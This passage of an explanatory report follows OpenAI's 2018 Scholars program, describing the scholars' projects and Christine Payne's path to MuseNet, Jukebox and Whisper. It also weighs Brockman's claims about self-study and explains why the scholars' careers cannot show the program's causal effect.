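Munashe Shumba's talk was called "Using Semantic Trees In Place of Sentences". A GitHub repository that is probably Shumba's, *SemanticTreeLSTM* by the user munashe5, refers to the paper *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2015). That paper introduced the Tree-LSTM, which processes a sentence according to its grammatical structure.

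A Tree-LSTM combines words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, so each step can receive information from several branches instead of only the word before. In "the old dog slept", it could first combine "the old dog", then join that phrase to "slept". An ordinary LSTM is the special case in which every step has only one branch below it.

The 2015 paper tested Tree-LSTMs on judging how closely the meanings of two sentences are related and on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Tree-LSTMs did better than ordinary LSTMs and earlier systems on both tasks. A search found no account of Shumba's data, his changes to the method or how well his version worked.

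Ifu Aniemeka's talk was called "Physics Net". The search found no description of the network, its training data or its results, so it is unclear which problem Aniemeka worked on.

Hannah Davis spoke on "Generating Emotional Landscapes". AI Grant, a program that funds work on AI, had supported an earlier, similar-sounding project of hers, a dataset of scenery that evokes different emotions. According to a biography of Davis from Strange Loop, a software conference, she received the grant in 2017 and was also working on an algorithm to write film music. The sources for these two projects don't connect either one to her Scholars project. The talk's title suggests that she generated landscapes of some kind, but not how she did so or whether they were images.

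The search found no project title, code or recorded talk for Dolapo Martins or Sophia Arakelyan. They may still have presented on 20 September, since OpenAI may not have published every talk. The only evidence found that they completed final projects is OpenAI's statement that all eight scholars did.

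## What the scholars did afterwards

When the program ended, OpenAI announced that all eight scholars were "going on to work or teach within machine learning". It did not name their employers, schools or job titles. Christine McLeavey Payne's career is the easiest to check because she stayed at OpenAI and is named on several of its major publications.

### Payne's move to the OpenAI staff

Payne entered the OpenAI Fellows program in autumn 2018. She told Bhutani that it began with a two-month curriculum of papers and projects on topics such as reinforcement learning, generative models and attention. She planned to do her project with the group studying interactions between agents, which she had been working on in July. She was also joining OpenAI's language and safety teams to improve Clara, her music generator, by trying other language models and using people's preferences in training. She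 said OpenAI was teaching her the "sense of scientific discipline" she had missed by not doing a doctorate, by which she meant designing more rigorous experiments and spending more time on papers.

On 17 May 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that all six Fellows in the autumn class had finished research projects and were joining its technical staff. The announcement mentions classical music among the Fellows' fields, which fits Payne. She therefore had a permanent research job less than a year after starting the Scholars program, although she had taken several online courses beforehand.

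### MuseNet

Three weeks before that announcement, OpenAI had released MuseNet, a neural network that generates musical pieces up to four minutes long for up to ten instruments. The suggested citation in OpenAI's *MuseNet* (2019) lists Payne as the only author.

Like Clara, MuseNet composes by repeatedly predicting the next symbol in a piece. Both programs learned from MIDI files, and Classical Archives supplied music for both. MuseNet's training set was much broader, with hundreds of thousands of files that included pop, jazz, African, Indian and Arabic music.

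MuseNet's symbols, or tokens, also developed from Payne's earlier work. OpenAI tried a chordwise encoding again but chose a system closer to Clara's notewise one. In OpenAI's example, "piano:v72:G1" starts the note G1 on the piano at volume 72, "wait:12" lets time pass, and "piano:v0:G1" ends the note by setting its volume to zero. MuseNet's note tokens combine instrument, volume and pitch, whereas Clara's symbols for starting a note had no volume.

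The largest change was from an LSTM to a Transformer. An LSTM stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can directly use any earlier token within its context, the stretch of music it can take into account. For the token at position i, an attention head gives each token j up to that point a weight αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors the network calculates from the two tokens and d is the number of entries in each vector. One head might give a high weight to the start of a melody hundreds of tokens back.

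MuseNet has 72 layers with 24 attention heads each and a context of 4,096 tokens, so each head must compare about 8.4 million pairs of tokens. To make this practical, OpenAI used techniques from its Sparse Transformer, a version of the Transformer for long sequences. One technique saves memory by recalculating intermediate results during training instead of storing them all. Each note takes one token to start and another to end, so the context can hold at most about 2,000 notes, and fewer in practice because waits also take up tokens.

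Payne had found that Clara's notewise model struggled with long-term structure. OpenAI wrote that MuseNet's long context "may be one reason" it did better. OpenAI was right to be cautious, because MuseNet also received extra information about structure. Notes that sound together share a marker for their time, and each note in a chord has a marker for its place in the chord. Two more markers give the position in the whole piece. One identifies which of 128 parts the music has reached, and the other counts down from 127 to 0 as the end approaches. OpenAI did not report results with any of these features removed, so their separate effects are unknown.

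MuseNet also gave users more control. During training, each piece began with tokens for its composer or style and its instruments. A user could later start with tokens such as Rachmaninoff and piano to make the model more likely to produce that kind of music. The instrument tokens strongly influenced the output, but it could still include other instruments. In one demonstration, OpenAI gave the model the first six notes of a Chopin nocturne and asked for a pop piece with piano, drums, bass and guitar. The full band entered after about 30 seconds, though OpenAI listed Chopin with bass and drums as a difficult pairing for MuseNet.

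OpenAI transposed the training music to provide more examples, as with Clara, and also varied the volume and, in some versions, the speed. During training, MuseNet learned to distinguish real music from its own earlier output, much as the discriminator in a GAN does. OpenAI used the resulting ratings to choose among generated samples, which Nadja Rhodes had done by hand for her Twitter bot.

OpenAI's post has no accuracy figures or listening test, but its web page played random samples, which are better evidence of typical quality than hand-picked ones. The reviewer in *Birth of a Prodigy*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, thought the imitations of Chopin and Mozart were especially good, but found that the music often meandered, that its use of harmony and form was shallow, and that the synthesizer made it sound stiff. The school had some reason to be generous, since Payne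 had completed one of its courses. According to *Christine Payne*, a 2020 speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, MuseNet was also used to co-compose a piece for the BBC Philharmonic.

MuseNet no longer appears to be available. *Birth of a Prodigy* reported that the demonstration would run until 12 May 2019 and that OpenAI then aimed to make the model open-source. But the online tool stayed up until around the time ChatGPT became public, in late 2022, according to Sandzer-Bell (2023) in *How to use OpenAI Musenet with AudioCipher*. A later note on the same page, last updated in October 2024, describes MuseNet as turned off. MuseTree, an independent program that relied on MuseNet, also stopped working, which suggests that it had used OpenAI's servers and had no copy of the model.

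### Payne's later work at OpenAI

Payne next worked on Jukebox, which generates audio directly. MIDI files, by contrast, cannot represent a singer's voice or the exact sound of an instrument. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) lists her as one of three equal lead contributors.

Recorded sound makes the sequences far longer. A four-minute song at CD quality has more than ten million time steps, compared with the 4,096 tokens in MuseNet's context. Jukebox uses an autoencoder to compress the sound into codes at three levels of detail. At the most compressed level, one code replaces 128 time steps, so a second of music needs about 345 codes, and a Transformer with a context of 8,192 codes covers about 24 seconds. Two more Transformers then add finer detail, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the codes back into sound.

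OpenAI trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs. Users could specify an artist, a genre and lyrics, and the model produced a song with singing. OpenAI wrote in its paper *Jukebox* that the songs had convincing short passages but lacked larger patterns such as repeated choruses. Clara had shown a similar problem. Jukebox also took about nine hours to produce one minute of music. Ten musicians who tried it did not find it immediately useful for their work.

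Payne became a mentor in 2020. OpenAI lists her as mentor to Alethea Power, whose project examined how the language model GPT-2 represents grammar.

Payne then moved from music to speech and appears in later publications as Christine McLeavey. She is fifth of six authors on *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which describes Whisper, a system that transcribes and translates speech. The researchers trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. It is a Transformer whose output begins with tokens for the language and the task, similar to MuseNet's composer tokens. The researchers found that its accuracy and robustness approached those of people on speech datasets it had not trained on. OpenAI released the trained models publicly, which it had not done with MuseNet. The paper does not specify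 which parts of the work were Payne's.

By 2024 she was managing other researchers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a model that handles speech, text and images, lists her as audio manager and a core contributor. Girl Geek X's undated biography, *Christine McLeavey*, says she manages OpenAI's Multimodal team, which suggests a wider role at some point. The latest dated source for her position, OpenAI Forum's program for its *Music is Math* event on 26 February 2025, says she manages the Exploratory Audio Research team, which works on ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI later combined several teams to focus on audio, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI merges internal teams to fix audio AI accuracy gap*, so her title may have changed.

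### The other seven scholars

Most of the evidence for the other seven dates from 2018. Their later careers have not yet been properly researched, so the gaps below don't show that anyone left machine learning.

| Scholar | Evidence of work or plans after the program |
|---|---|
| Holly Grimm | Workshop paper at NeurIPS in December 2018; artworks made with CycleGAN |
| Nadja Rhodes | Advice for future scholars in October 2018; plan to collect new test data for her bot |
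| Dolapo Martins | Plan to take a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in linguistics |
| Munashe Shumba | Founded Everyday AI before the program and took leave from it for the summer |
| Hannah Davis | OpenAI's statement about all eight |
| Ifu Aniemeka | OpenAI's statement about all eight |
| Sophia Arakelyan | OpenAI's statement about all eight |

Grimm has the clearest record of continued work in the field. Her paper and artworks show that she kept using machine learning, but they do not show whether it became her main occupation. Rhodes's posts from that autumn do not make clear whether she returned to Microsoft or took a job in machine learning.

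Martins and Shumba made their plans before the program ended. It is unconfirmed whether Martins enrolled in or completed either degree, or what later happened to Shumba's company and his role in it.

### OpenAI's and Brockman's claims

OpenAI's statement that all eight were going on to work or teach in machine learning was about their next steps. It was probably well informed, since the company had just spent three months with them and one was about to become a Fellow. In October, OpenAI also said that the first class had led to hires at the company. But Payne is the only one whose later employment in the field is confirmed here. Grimm's paper and art support the statement if it is read broadly, and Shumba's company and Martins's plans are consistent with it.

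The statement also covers very different outcomes. Payne changed professions, while Shumba was already running an AI company before the summer. If he went back to it, he would count toward the eight whether or not the program affected his career.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, began studying machine learning seriously in November 2018. About nine months later, he wrote in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that he knew from the Fellows and Scholars programs that software engineers with a solid grounding in linear algebra and probability could become machine-learning engineers "with just a few months of self study".

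His own experience supports a modest version of this. His first attempt, in 2017, was to train a network to imitate human players of the video game *Dota 2*, but small bugs kept corrupting his results, and a colleague soon found a better method that didn't need his code. In late 2018 he set aside three months to build a chatbot, using parts of the Fellows curriculum. He trained an LSTM and then a Transformer, and learned how an existing language model worked by making large changes to its code. After the three months he felt ready for a real project. Six months later, he was "starting to feel competent" but had not mastered the field. He also had unusual help, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, advised him on the project.

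Rhodes is a closer test of the claim than Payne because she was already a software engineer, while Payne came from science and music. Rhodes built a working system in three months but did not test it properly, so she had learned to build models faster than to evaluate them. Payne spent about six months as a Fellow before she joined the staff, and was still learning to design rigorous experiments during that time.

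These cases show that some people can start useful work in machine learning after a few months of full-time study. Brockman went further and wrote that most good programmers who know the mathematics, or are willing to learn it, could move into the field. To support that, he would need to know how many such people tried and how many gave up. The two programs can't provide those numbers, because OpenAI chose the participants. OpenAI also had an interest in encouraging people to try, and Brockman's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

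### Why the careers cannot measure the program's effect

The program's effect on a scholar is the difference between the scholar's outcome with the program and what it would have been without it. For the eight scholars, only the outcome with the program can be observed.

Even if all eight scholars went on to work in machine learning, that record wouldn't show how many did so because of the program. It would have produced eight new careers in the field if none would have entered it otherwise, but only two if six would have done so anyway.

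The scholars were more likely than eight random applicants to have entered the field without the program, because OpenAI picked them from more than 700 people partly for technical skill and self-motivation. Payne and Rhodes had both begun studying the subject before the program. But Rhodes had failed to get into a company residency, so the program may have given her an opportunity she could not easily have found elsewhere.

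A fairer test would compare the scholars with similar applicants who were not accepted. OpenAI could have listed, say, 30 strong candidates and chosen eight by lottery, then used the other 22 to estimate Y(0), the outcome without the program. Eight scholars would still be a very small sample. If each had a 69% chance of ending up in machine learning, independently of the others, all eight would do so about 5% of the time, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. Even if all eight succeeded, the true success rate could therefore be well below 100%.

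Unlike a count of jobs, individual histories can show how one step led to another. Payne built Clara for the program, continued to work on it as a Fellow, and used some of its methods in MuseNet. The Scholars program clearly shaped her route, but she might have reached a similar job without it. Her career is easier to follow than the other scholars' careers partly because OpenAI publishes so much about its own staff and products. A scholar who taught machine learning at a local college could have fulfilled OpenAI's prediction just as well and left far less public evidence.
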